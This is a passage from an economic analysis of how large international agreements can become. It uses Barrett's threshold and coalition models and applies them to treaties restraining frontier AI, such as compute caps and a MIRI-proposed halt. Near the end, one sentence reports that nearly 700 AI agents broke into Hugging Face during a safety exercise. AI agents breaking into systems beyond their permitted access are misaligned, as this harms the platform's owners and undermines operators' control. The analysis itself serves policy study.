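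A single state makes a different comparison. If the other four contribute 6 units each, it can supply the last 6 or drop back to 1. Dropping back saves it 17.5 in costs but loses it 5 units of benefit and brings on the catastrophe. It supplies its share if X is at least 12.5. For N states, the two tests are:

- worthwhile for the group: X ≥ (T/N − N)²/2
- worthwhile for each state if the others do their part: X ≥ (T/N − 1)²/2

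When the second condition holds, full participation is an equilibrium. When only the first holds, states face a prisoners' dilemma over the catastrophe itself.

Barrett found it surprising that this middle range exists only because contributions also have benefits unrelated to the catastrophe. Without those benefits, X would have to be at least 18, the cost of 6 units, to pass either test. The benefits lower that minimum to 0.5 for the group, which values each unit at 5, but only to 12.5 for a single state, which values it at 1.

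### What a treaty does when the loss is large

If X = 18, each state gets 12 when all contribute 6 units. If each contributes only 1, the catastrophe happens and each gets −13.5. This second outcome is also an equilibrium, because a state trying to avert the catastrophe alone would have to supply 26 units at a cost of 338.

In Barrett's model, members move first, which is enough to select the good equilibrium. If one state left, the other four would each cut their contribution from 6 units to 5.75. The state outside would then have to supply 7 units to prevent the catastrophe, and it would be just willing to do so. It could not free-ride by leaving, because it would contribute more than it did as a member and its payoff would fall from 12 to 5.5. Barrett shows that all states join whenever a treaty can avoid the catastrophe through this kind of coordination.

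Without a treaty, people often fail to coordinate. Barrett discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players each received €40 and could contribute up to €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than €120 in total, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players could not communicate, let alone agree on a treaty.

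### What happens in the middle range

Now suppose X = 8, so the group should avoid the catastrophe but each state would rather leave the work to others. If one state left a five-state treaty, the other four would contribute 25 units between them, knowing that the outsider would supply the last 5. The outsider would get 17.5 instead of 12, so the full coalition is unstable.

Barrett finds that full membership is rarely stable in this range. In his example with 20 states and a threshold of 600, the range runs from a loss X of 50, where avoiding the catastrophe becomes worthwhile, to 420.5, above which coordination succeeds. Full membership is never stable within it. With a threshold of 4,000, the range runs from 16,200 to 19,800.5, and full membership is stable only when X is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5.

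He adds that if all the states cannot sustain avoidance, a smaller group cannot either. The five-state example suggests an exception. Suppose four states are members and one of them considers leaving. The remaining three would need 5 units from each of the two outsiders, and neither outsider would supply them unless it trusted the other to do the same. Without that trust, the three would have to supply 24 units themselves and would be slightly worse off than if they gave up. The state that left would then get 2.5 instead of 10.5, so it stays, and the four members avoid the catastrophe.

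*Dynamic cooperation with tipping points in the climate system* (2017) reports a similar "threshold-equilibrium" in a dynamic model. In some cases, the stable coalition is just large enough for its members to invest in avoiding the catastrophe.

A threshold can also have no effect on membership. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements: The Role of Climate Tipping*, find that possible tipping does not change the stable number of participants if only a high level of emissions would trigger it. In the five-state example, this would be like a threshold of 5 units or less, which the states would reach without any agreement.

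### A threshold that nobody can locate

Uncertainty about the size of the loss changes little. If states care only about expected payoffs, a 50 per cent chance of losing 36 has the same effect as a certain loss of 18. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, where everybody knew the deadline but not how much damage missing it would cause.

Uncertainty about the threshold does much more harm. Suppose X is still 18, but the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 60. Its average is still 30. Each unit contributed now lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1/60 and the expected loss by 0.3. A state's expected payoff is

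Q − q²/2 − 18(1 − Q/60) = 1.3Q − q²/2 − 18.

The jump has disappeared and benefits are linear again, at 1.3 per unit. The constant 18 does not affect any state's choice. This is the standard case in different units, so the stable coalition has three members.

| | Total contributed | Chance of avoiding the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each state acts alone | 6.5 | 11% |
| Three members | 14.3 | 24% |
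| All five act jointly | 32.5 | 54% |

If the threshold were known to be 30, a treaty would deliver 30 units and certain safety. When the threshold is uncertain, the five states would ideally contribute 32.5 units, but the stable coalition delivers less than half of that. Barrett also notes that uncertainty about the threshold can make countries want to do more yet cause them to do less. The same would apply to catastrophic AI risk if nobody knew how much restraint would avert it.

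The calculation assumes that total contributions stay inside the range. At the upper end of the range, the catastrophe becomes impossible and each further unit is worth only 1 again. States can coordinate on contributing up to that level if the loss is large enough. The next table gives the smallest loss that makes removing all risk worthwhile, first for the group and then for each state if the others contribute their shares.

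| Threshold lies between | Loss needed for the group | Loss needed for each state |
|---|---|---|
| 30 exactly | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 29 and 31 | 0.7 | 13.5 |
| 25 and 35 | 4 | 60 |
| 20 and 40 | 12 | 140 |
| 0 and 60 | 84 | 660 |

A narrow range of possible thresholds hardly matters, but a wide one prevents coordination unless the losses from catastrophe are enormous. If the range runs from 25 to 35, for instance, each state would have to contribute 7 units to remove all risk. The seventh unit costs a state 6 more than its ordinary benefit from that unit and lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1, so the loss X has to be at least 60.

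Barrett's published figures rise much faster. For his 20 states, the loss needed for coordination rises from 421 when the threshold is known to be 600 to 8,703 when it lies somewhere between 590 and 610. The second figure seems too high, because if the other 19 states contribute 30.5 units each, the last one gains nothing by contributing less once the loss reaches 590. For a range of 450 to 750, the same test gives 10,950, which is closer to Barrett's 13,323. His conclusion therefore holds for wide uncertainty, but a little uncertainty need not destroy coordination.

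Laboratory results fit this reading. In the experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), fear of a known threshold made collective action "virtually assured", even when the players did not know how large the loss would be. Collective action was not assured when the threshold's location was uncertain. In theory, it succeeds when this uncertainty is below a certain level and fails above it. Barrett and Dannenberg then looked for that level and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it.

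Better science could therefore help a treaty by narrowing the range. Barrett is cautious about this, because the known warning signs of a threshold are fallible and appear only when it is near, when avoiding it may be very expensive. He also suggests, tongue in cheek, replacing the unknown threshold with a known one by programming a doomsday machine to cause a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases.

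### Fixed costs

Fixed costs can also create a jump. A state may have to build a laboratory or set up an inspectorate before it can contribute its first unit. *Global Public Good Agreements with Fixed Costs* (Finus and Furini, 2024) studies a two-stage membership game in which contributing has both a fixed cost and a cost that varies with the amount. Members pay their own fixed costs in one version and share them in the other.

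They find that fixed costs can lead to corner solutions, in which contributions sit at a limit such as zero. This produces several patterns of coalition formation, six according to an abstract for a seminar at the University of Bologna (2024). In some of them, stable agreements are large and greatly increase global welfare, so the paradox of cooperation may not hold.

A simple example with five states, which is not Finus and Furini's own model, shows how this can happen. Each state that contributes anything bears a fixed cost F, on top of the usual q²/2. A state acting alone gains at most 0.5 before the fixed cost, so it contributes nothing if F is above 0.5. In a coalition of n states, each member that contributes provides n units, which adds n²/2 to the members' joint payoff before the fixed cost, so members contribute only if n²/2 is at least F.

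| Fixed cost F | Stable members | Possible gain | Gain secured | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.5 | 14 | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 47% |
| 6 | 4 | 32.5 | 24 | 74% |
| 8.5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

In the last row, each of the five members gets 25 − 12.5 − 8.5 = 4. If one left, each of the other four would add only 8 to their joint payoff before the fixed cost of 8.5, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. The coalition is stable because every member is indispensable, as in the earlier example with constant marginal cost. Among the rows with a fixed cost, membership again rises as the possible gain falls. But the five-member agreement still secures a gain of 20, more than the three-member agreement does without a fixed cost.

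A fixed cost of 8.5 raises the share of the possible gain that the agreement secures, but it leaves the states worse off overall. Total welfare is 20, compared with 40.5 under the coalition of three without a fixed cost, because in that case outsiders contribute too and no state incurs F.

Sharing the cost can shrink the coalition. If the members could share one facility that cost 8.5 in total, three of them would find it worthwhile to contribute. A fourth state would stay out, because it would get 9 by doing so and about 5.9 by joining. Membership would fall from five to three, although total welfare would rise from 20 to 23.

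States coordinate over membership here, but the treaty still has to hold members to their contributions. If the other four each contributed 5 units regardless, the fifth would save 21 in costs and lose only 5 in benefits by contributing nothing. A treaty has less to do under a known threshold with a large loss, because a state that expects the others to contribute then wants to contribute as well.

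It also has to convince each member that the others would stop if that member left, which is hard to believe once they have paid the fixed cost of building their facilities. The remaining four would carry on at 4 units each. The state that left would contribute 1 unit and get 16.5, not counting its own past outlay, compared with 12.5 as a member. The game would again be the standard case, in which a coalition of three is stable. A fixed cost therefore supports a large coalition most reliably if it recurs, as the running costs of an inspectorate do, or if members pay it only after membership is settled.

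### Increasing returns to a new technology

Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more states adopt them, because producers learn, factories grow or users share a network. In 2006, Barrett concluded that treaties targeting breakthrough technologies generally could not do better than treaties limiting emissions, except where the technology has increasing returns.

Barrett (2022) describes a game in which each country either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one, and each switch can lower the cost of the new one. The game is either a prisoners' dilemma or a coordination game, depending on the returns to adoption.

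Suppose each of the five states can contribute one unit by adopting a new technology, and each unit is worth 1 to every state, as before. Adopting costs 3 if only one state does it. The table shows what a state gains by adopting when the cost stays at 3, and when each further adoption lowers it by 0.4 or 0.7 for all adopters.

| Other states that have adopted | Constant cost | Cost falls by 0.4 | Cost falls by 0.7 |
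|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Increasing returns do not by themselves remove the prisoners' dilemma. If each adoption lowers the cost to every other state by 0.4, a state still loses by adopting, even when all the others have done so. If the reduction is 0.7, a fourth state gains by adopting after three others have, and so does a fifth. Once all five have adopted, each gets 4.8 and would get only 4 by withdrawing. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because the first state to adopt would lose 2.

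Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, argue that climate negotiations may have this structure. In such games, a state's gain from acting rises with the number of others that act. This creates a "tipping set", a group whose switch from the bad equilibrium to the good one leads all the others to follow. In the example, any three states form such a set. If three adopt together, each gets 1.4 even if no others follow, so they take no risk by going first. If only two adopted and no others followed, each would lose 0.3.

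The treaty therefore needs to bring together only three states, with no penalties for the other two, but it must make the three confident that all of them will act. That is harder if they disagree about how fast the cost will fall, since nobody would follow if it fell by 0.4 per adoption. The states could also settle on the wrong technology. Barrett (2013) observes that treaties on technical standards can use network effects to sustain full participation, but may achieve only a second-best outcome.

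### Research before adoption

Barrett's 2006 answer changes if the treaty pays for the research that comes before adoption. Research can make the technology so cheap that each state adopts it out of self-interest, even without increasing returns.

Suppose the technology would cost each state 3, but a research programme costing 10 in total would reduce this to 0.9. Each state would then adopt it even if no other did, because its own unit brings it a benefit of 1. If all five adopted, each would gain 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 before paying for the research. The adoption stage would no longer have a bad equilibrium, so the treaty would not have to monitor or enforce adoption.

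States would free-ride on funding the research instead. Two states would together gain 8.2, less than the programme costs, while three would gain 12.3, more than it costs, so the stable coalition has three members. Each member pays about 3.3 and nets almost 0.8, while the two outsiders pay nothing and gain 4.1 each. This small coalition still secures the full possible gain of 10.5, because every state adopts the technology and the programme costs the same however many states pay for it.

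Every state would rather be one of the two outsiders, so the treaty has to settle who pays. The treaty also depends on a reasonable estimate of how much research is enough. If success could come at any level of spending within a wide range, each further payment would raise the probability of success only slightly, and the states would face the same difficulty as with a threshold they cannot locate.

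## Large coalitions without changing the payoff functions

A rival explanation for small coalitions is the rules of the membership game. Under the standard rules, a state that leaves a coalition of ten can expect the other nine to continue without it permanently. Harstad (2024) observes in *On International Cooperation* that this gives free riders a lot of power.

The examples below keep the standard payoffs for ten states and change one rule at a time. Each state gets 9.5 if there is no agreement and 50 if all ten join. Under the standard rules, three states join.

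### What a departing state expects

Suppose that states can leave a coalition but not return, and that each foresees who would leave after it. A coalition of four is still unstable, because a member does better by leaving the other three. But if a member left a coalition of five, another would follow, leaving three. The first to leave would get a payoff of 15.5 instead of 17.5, so it stays. Coalitions of six and seven would shrink to five, and the next stable size is eight. A coalition of eight secures 76 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 12 per cent for a coalition of three.

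Harstad lists stable coalition sizes of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 for linear benefits and quadratic costs, taking the numbers from a 2001 paper by Ray and Vohra. In the standard case, the rule as he describes it gives 12 and 18 instead of 13 and 20. Among a hundred states, the largest stable coalition would have 79 members.

Foresight of this kind lies between two extremes, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* explains:

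| What a departing state expects | Largest stable coalition among ten states |
|---|---|
| The others carry on | 3 |
| Others leave too, as long as they gain by it | 8 |
| The agreement collapses | 10 |

Expecting the coalition to collapse is hard to justify under the standard rules, because the nine remaining states would each get 41.5 by carrying on and only 9.5 by giving up.

### Waiting for the missing state

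The nine may have a reason to stop if they can negotiate again. In *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, Kováč and Schmidt (2019) let states hold new talks in every period until some of them sign a permanent agreement. States discount the future, valuing a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now.

Suppose δ = 0.8 and everyone expects all ten states to join, but one stays away. If the other nine sign without it, each gets 41.5 in every period. If they wait, each gets 9.5 now and 50 in every later period, which is worth as much as 41.9 in every period, so they wait. The absent state gets 9.5 instead of 50 for one period and gains nothing in return, so it does better by joining at once.

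In the standard case, a coalition of n states holds together in this way if

δ > ((n − 2)/(n − 1))².

The minimum discount factor is 0.79 for ten states and 0.98 for a hundred, so the time between rounds of talks matters. If states discount the future by 3 per cent a year, annual talks can support a coalition of up to 69 states, but talks every five years can support only 15.

The same reasoning supports smaller coalitions. With ten states and δ = 0.8, every size from two to ten is possible, depending on what states expect to happen in the next round. Kováč and Schmidt describe these expectations as self-fulfilling.

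So far, states have expected the same members to join in each round. Kováč and Schmidt also consider a version in which chance selects the members anew each time. A state that waits may then be an outsider later, so it demands more to sign now. With δ = 0.6, for example, a coalition of seven gives each member 27.5, while waiting for another coalition of seven is worth 24.6 on average, so the seven sign. If one dropped out, the other six would get only 22 each by signing and would wait instead, so none of the seven can free-ride by leaving. Coalitions of six and eight are also possible. At δ = 0.9, states would sign only an agreement that includes all ten, and they might never sign one.

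In this version, the temptation to free-ride helps to enlarge the coalition. If outsiders contribute nothing, the smallest coalition that will sign includes roughly a fraction 2 − 1/δ of all states, provided that δ is at least 1/2 and this gives more members than the one-shot game. The result does not depend on linear benefits either. In Kováč and Schmidt's example with ten states, where benefits level off and members move first, the coalition has five members in the one-shot game and all ten when δ = 0.9.

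This result depends on what states can do while they wait. If they can sign a temporary agreement for one period, a state that stays away may free-ride on it. Kováč and Schmidt let members withdraw from the temporary talks, so the interim coalition shrinks to the one-shot size and offers little to free-ride on. Permanent coalitions of seven and eight then remain possible at δ = 0.6. If members could not withdraw, no coalition above the one-shot size would sign a permanent agreement. Kováč and Schmidt defend their assumption by arguing that international law leaves states free to join or not.

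Karp and Sakamoto's model has no permanent commitments. As Kováč and Schmidt describe it, members decide at the start of each period whether to keep the coalition or dissolve it. If they dissolve it, a new stable coalition is immediately selected at random. A lasting agreement can emerge after several that each last only one period. States keep an agreement because of what they expect would happen if they reopened negotiations, so it can be effective even if nobody has promised to stay.

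### Treaties that leave out investment

Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, obtain large coalitions without allowing members to withdraw from temporary talks. In their model, a treaty can limit emissions but not dictate how much each state invests in clean technology, and its members choose how long it lasts.

Harstad explains why a short treaty discourages investment. A state that has already built renewable capacity can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for larger cuts at the next talks. States foresee this, so they invest no more before the talks than they would without an agreement. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A long treaty avoids it but locks in the current membership.

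If every expected member joins, the coalition signs a long treaty. If one stays away, the rest may prefer a one-period treaty, so that the missing state can join next time. Investment falls in the meantime, which also hurts the state that stayed away.

The payoffs have familiar shapes, with linear damage from emissions and quadratic costs for both energy cuts and investment. If all the cost and damage parameters equal 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, each state in a long treaty among ten gains 40.5 per period from the energy cuts and another 40.5 from the extra investment. A state that stays out for one period gets 72 from the other nine's energy cuts. If it joins, it gets 40.5 now plus the next period's investment gain, worth 36.5 today. That totals 77, so it joins. If investment did not depend on the treaty's length, the state would compare 72 with 40.5 and stay out.

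Two conditions limit the size of the coalition. A member must prefer joining to free-riding for one period, and the others must prefer waiting for a missing member to locking in a smaller coalition. Both depend on χ, which measures how steeply the marginal cost of investment rises compared with that of energy cuts. With n members, the conditions are:

- for the member: n ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ), with no limit if χ is at most δ
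- for the others: n ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((χ + δ)/(χ + 1)))

The table applies them with δ = 0.9, assuming that there are enough states.

| χ | Limit from the member's choice | Limit from the others' choice | Largest coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 22 | 22 |
| 0.5 | none | 30 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 21 | 40 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 120 | 3 |

When investment is cheap, a short treaty reduces it so much that a large group would rather go ahead without the missing state. When investment is expensive, there is little of it to lose, so states gain by free-riding and the coalition shrinks to three.

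The result depends on both parts of the rule change. Harstad shows that coalitions are again limited to three members if either the treaty's length is fixed or the treaty can cover investment as well as emissions. A less complete treaty can therefore attract more members. He also cites Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), who changed the timing so that short treaties cause no hold-up problem and again found small coalitions.

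### Repeated play and credible punishment

States may also punish a breach in later periods. Harstad considers the harshest simple rule, under which all cooperation ends for good if any state contributes less than it promised. In the standard case with ten states, a state that breaks its promise gets 90.5 once and 9.5 in every later period, instead of 50 in every period. It keeps its promise if δ is at least a half, and the same minimum applies for any number of states. If δ is lower, the agreement can require smaller contributions. At δ = 0.4, states can sustain 80 per cent of the ideal increase in contributions, which secures 96 per cent of the gains.

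Barrett doubted this kind of threat in his 1998 paper because, after a breach, all the states would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and nothing prevents them from doing so. He therefore required that the states imposing a punishment should not prefer to renegotiate.

In his model, each state either contributes or does not. If z states contribute, each of them gets −c + dz and every other state gets bz. A state that fails to contribute has to make amends by contributing alone for one period while the others withhold their contributions. Each of the others then gets b. If they forgave the breach, each would get −c + dN, where N is the number of states. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large, so full cooperation requires

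N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Punishment becomes less credible as N rises, because the states that impose it give up more. Barrett works through three examples:

| b | c | d | Largest number of states that can sustain full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 149 | 1 | 150 |

By the same formula, a cost of 199 with b = d = 1 would allow 200 states.

Large coalitions in this model come from the payoffs rather than from repetition. When b equals d, Barrett finds the same limit in a game that states play only once, and the payoffs are then those of the earlier example with constant marginal cost. The inverse link between coalition size and gains also holds here. In the last row, 150 states can cooperate fully, but each gains only 1. Barrett's theory is therefore weak evidence that the rules cause the paradox. Repetition produces large coalitions with standard payoffs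 if states believe in the harsh punishment, and Barrett gives good reasons why they might not.

### Modest targets, parallel treaties and exit costs

The remaining changes concern what the treaty requires of its members. Under the standard rules, members give one another's benefits the same weight as their own. Harstad lets them give one another's benefits a smaller weight, w, and thinks this may describe the voluntary pledges of the Paris Agreement. A coalition can then have up to 1 + 2/w members.

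With w = 2/9, all ten states join. Each contributes only two units more than it would alone. This is the same increase as in the standard coalition, but ten states make it instead of three, so the agreement secures 40 per cent of the possible gains instead of 12 per cent. Among a hundred states, the share is 4 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Modest targets therefore help a great deal but still fall far short of full cooperation.

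Several small treaties can have a similar effect. Harstad points out that each coalition is limited to three members, but the number of coalitions is not limited. With linear benefits, one treaty does not change the incentives in another, so nine of the ten states could form three groups of three and together secure 36 per cent of the gains. He cites Asheim and colleagues (2006), who found that two agreements can leave every state better off than a single global treaty.

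*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* adds a cost of leaving the coalition, such as damage to a state's reputation. States join or leave one at a time, according to their own payoffs, until none wants to switch. Benefits and damage are quadratic, and pollution harms only some states. The paper reports that an exit cost can enlarge the stable coalition.

In the standard case, an exit cost of 31.5 would hold a coalition of ten together but would not cause it to form, because a fourth state would still lose 1.5 by joining the first three. Exit costs are more useful when states differ, because an early member may otherwise want to leave once others have joined.

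The paper's method of sharing the payoff credits each country with the changes in the coalition's total payoff when that country joins or leaves, averaged over the possible orders of events. Countries can use this share to rule out sequences that would leave them worse off than acting alone. But myopic countries ignore this share when deciding whether to join, so for them the method divides the gains without affecting membership.

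### Functions and rules compared

The table brings the two explanations together for ten states. The altered rule is the one that lets states wait and negotiate again, with the same expected members each time and δ = 0.8.

| | Standard rules | Altered rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard functions** | 3 | any size from 2 to 10 |
| **Altered functions** | 2 with a cost of q³/3; 5 with a constant marginal cost of 4.5; 3 or 10 with the kinked cost curve | 2 to 9 with a cost of q³/3; 5 to 9 with a constant marginal cost of 4.5 |

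All ten states can join when only the cost function changes, as with Karp and Simon's kinked curve, or when only the rules change, so neither change is necessary. Some changes do not help, such as letting states choose a treaty's length when the treaty also covers investment.

The two explanations differ in how much negotiators can change, because Barrett treats the payoffs as given but negotiators have some control over procedure. Kováč and Schmidt suggest that small differences in how states negotiate may help explain why the Paris talks succeeded and the Copenhagen talks failed. But control over procedure is limited, because states can agree to change the rules. At δ = 0.7, nine states would gain by signing without the tenth, and they could rewrite a clause that required all ten to ratify.

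## What AI restraint costs a state, and the coalition sizes that follow

A state can restrain its frontier AI programme by using less compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems), by stopping certain research, or by halting the programme altogether. The cost curves for these options have different shapes. The examples below assume that benefits are linear, with each unit of restraint worth 1 to every state, so any difference in coalition size comes from the cost curves.

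### What the proposals would restrict

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². The cap is well below what frontier models use. Scher and colleagues estimate that even the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. States could keep using their existing AI systems.

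A cap on training would not by itself stop capabilities from improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the cap could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, so they also want to restrict research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have an international agency divide the relevant research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a banned one. The restrictions would cover better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of training on consumer hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

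Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would require large sacrifices. Its members would forgo beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and inspectors might learn secrets.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a milder agreement that caps only training compute, and asks how it should end. He surveyed eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

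Finke's proposal would slow a state's AI development somewhat for a few years, while MIRI's would require it to give up any benefits of more advanced AI for as long as the halt lasts.

### How many states have a programme to restrain

N is currently close to two. Scher and colleagues say that most frontier development is centred in the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor might take a couple of years. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months and assumes that some other states have much less, but not negligible, capability.

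The supply of chips keeps the number of states with frontier AI programmes low. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore contribute to an agreement by withholding equipment, even without frontier programmes. The examples below mostly use six states to represent a future in which a few more have caught up.

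### A cap on compute

Suppose each state has K₀ units of compute for frontier AI, and using K of them is worth v ln K to it. Every doubling of compute then adds the same value. A state that gives up q units bears a cost of

C(q) = v ln K₀ − v ln(K₀ − q).

The last unit still in use is worth v/K. An outsider gives up compute until that unit is worth 1, so it keeps v units. A member of a coalition of n continues until the unit is worth n, so it keeps v/n. This makes S(p), the contribution at which marginal cost equals p, equal to K₀ − v/p. Putting it into Karp and Simon's formula for the joiner's gain gives

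g(n) = ∫₁ⁿ (K₀ − v/p)dp − (n − 1)(K₀ − v/(n − 1))

= K₀(n − 1) − v ln n − K₀(n − 1) + v

= v(1 − ln n).

When an n-th state joins, it cuts its own compute by v − v/n, and the existing members cut theirs by a combined v/n. Total restraint therefore rises by v, regardless of the coalition's size. The newcomer loses v ln n by restraining itself, which grows with n. On balance, a second state gains 0.31v by joining, but a third would lose 0.10v and a fourth would lose 0.39v. The stable coalition has two members whatever v is, so the technology's value does not affect its size.

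The logarithm is convenient but not essential. If V(K) is the value of using K units, the cost of restraint has the same third derivative as V. When that derivative is positive, marginal cost is convex, and Karp and Simon's proposition limits the coalition to two. A positive third derivative means the value of an extra unit falls quickly at first and then more slowly as compute grows. K raised to any power between 0 and 1, such as the square root, has this property.

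If only two states are capable, a coalition limited to two members can include them both. The illustration below shows how much of the possible gain a two-state coalition secures as more states acquire frontier programmes, counting only the benefits to states with such programmes.

| Capable states | Share of the possible gains secured by two members |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 40% |
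| 6 | 24% |

On this cost curve, the small-coalition result is a weak objection to a US-China agreement today, but a stronger objection to a later agreement that has to cover several more states.

The pair needs roughly comparable stakes. If two states benefit equally from restraint but one values compute more, that state joins only if its v is at most about 2.6 times the other's. Above that ratio, its partner would offer too little restraint to justify what it gives up.

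A third state would lose only about a tenth of v by joining, so a modest inducement could bring it in. A sixth state would need much more, about 0.8v. The MIRI team suggests several inducements that go beyond the standard rules, including access to the coalition's supervised compute for members and import bans on AI services from states that stay out.

### What is known about returns to compute

The evidence on returns to compute is indirect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two AI powers in which the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. If a state valued the pace of research itself, this would again give a coalition of two. But Gan assumes the square-root relationship and does not estimate it from data.

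American export controls offer a rough natural experiment. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. Yet Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. If compute had constant or increasing returns, we would expect the shortage of advanced chips to have a larger effect.

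Copying could also explain why the gap is so small. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader also restrained itself, a follower would have less to copy, so China's experience under export controls may understate how much a joint cap would slow its progress.

Better algorithms do not change the result as long as value is logarithmic in compute. If they make each unit of compute three times as productive, they add v ln 3 to the value of any amount of compute but leave the value of one more unit unchanged. A state therefore loses the same value from a given cut in compute. The cut does less for safety, however, because the state can do more with the compute it keeps.

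### Whether a state would restrain itself at all

The limit of two also requires that each state would make some cut without an agreement. A state that can still choose how many chips to buy meets this condition easily, because the last chip it buys is worth about what it costs, so cancelling that purchase loses the state almost nothing. Including the price of chips changes the formula for g(n), but the limit is still two members.

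A state with a fixed stock of scarce chips may value its last unit of compute far more than the safety it would gain by switching that unit off. Let m be the ratio of the two. When m is above 1, no state cuts anything alone, and the stable coalition is larger:

| Ratio m | Stable members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 |

With six states and m = 3, four states join the coalition and each cuts its compute by a quarter. Together they secure 46 per cent of the possible gains, about twice the share that a two-member coalition secures when states would restrain themselves anyway. The larger coalition forms because a smaller one would cut little or nothing.

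Training pauses at two AI companies in 2026 provide weak evidence on this condition. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company was carrying out an international agreement, so each presumably judged that the pause was worth its cost.

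But these pauses were short and covered particular kinds of work. A company may also pause to protect its reputation or avoid legal liability, which matter less to a state. The episodes suggest that the first units of restraint can benefit the party that exercises them, but they provide little evidence about the cost of a long halt or whether a government would accept one.

### A complete halt

MIRI's proposal is closer to a choice between continuing and stopping. Its cap is below the scale at which developers already train models, and its research ban is meant to keep them from advancing through research instead. If a halt counts as one unit of restraint and costs a state c, this is the earlier model with constant marginal cost. For c above 1, the stable coalition size is c rounded up, if enough states have programmes to halt. If one state's halt is worth b to each state instead of 1, c/b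 replaces c.

When c = 3.2, four of the six capable states halt. They secure 67 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 24 per cent for a pair with a compute cap.

With only two capable states, both halt if c is above 1 and no more than 2. If c is 3.2, neither halts, because a halt is worth only 2 to the two states combined, not because of free-riding. A state that shared MIRI's views might put c/b below 1 and be willing to halt alone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate an agreement, but concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt.

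The cost c also includes verification. In Gan's illustrative example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. Compute keeps accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed research would catch up, and the more monitoring is needed to deter it. The pause could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if it cost twice as much. Even 31.8 months is about half of Finke's five-year term. The exact durations depend on Gan's assumptions, but a state's cost can start below its gain and rise above it while the agreement is in force.

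### Why a decisive capability leads to jumps

Some governments may pursue frontier AI because they expect a decisive capability, one that gives whoever reaches it a lasting military or economic advantage. For such a state, a small cut that still lets it reach the capability costs little. The cut that makes it miss the capability costs a great deal, and further cuts cost little because the advantage is already lost. Total cost is then no longer convex, since those further cuts cost less than the one before them.

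Suppose each of six states can give up a tenth of its programme without losing anything, but any deeper cut forfeits a capability worth 3. A state that moves from a tenth to a complete halt adds 0.9 units of restraint. Three members together value that at 2.7, so they stay at a tenth. Four members value it at 3.6, so they halt completely. No coalition stops halfway, because halving a programme would forfeit the whole capability and supply less than half the extra restraint. The stable coalition here has four members. The limit of two or three no longer holds because S(p) jumps from 0.1 to 1.

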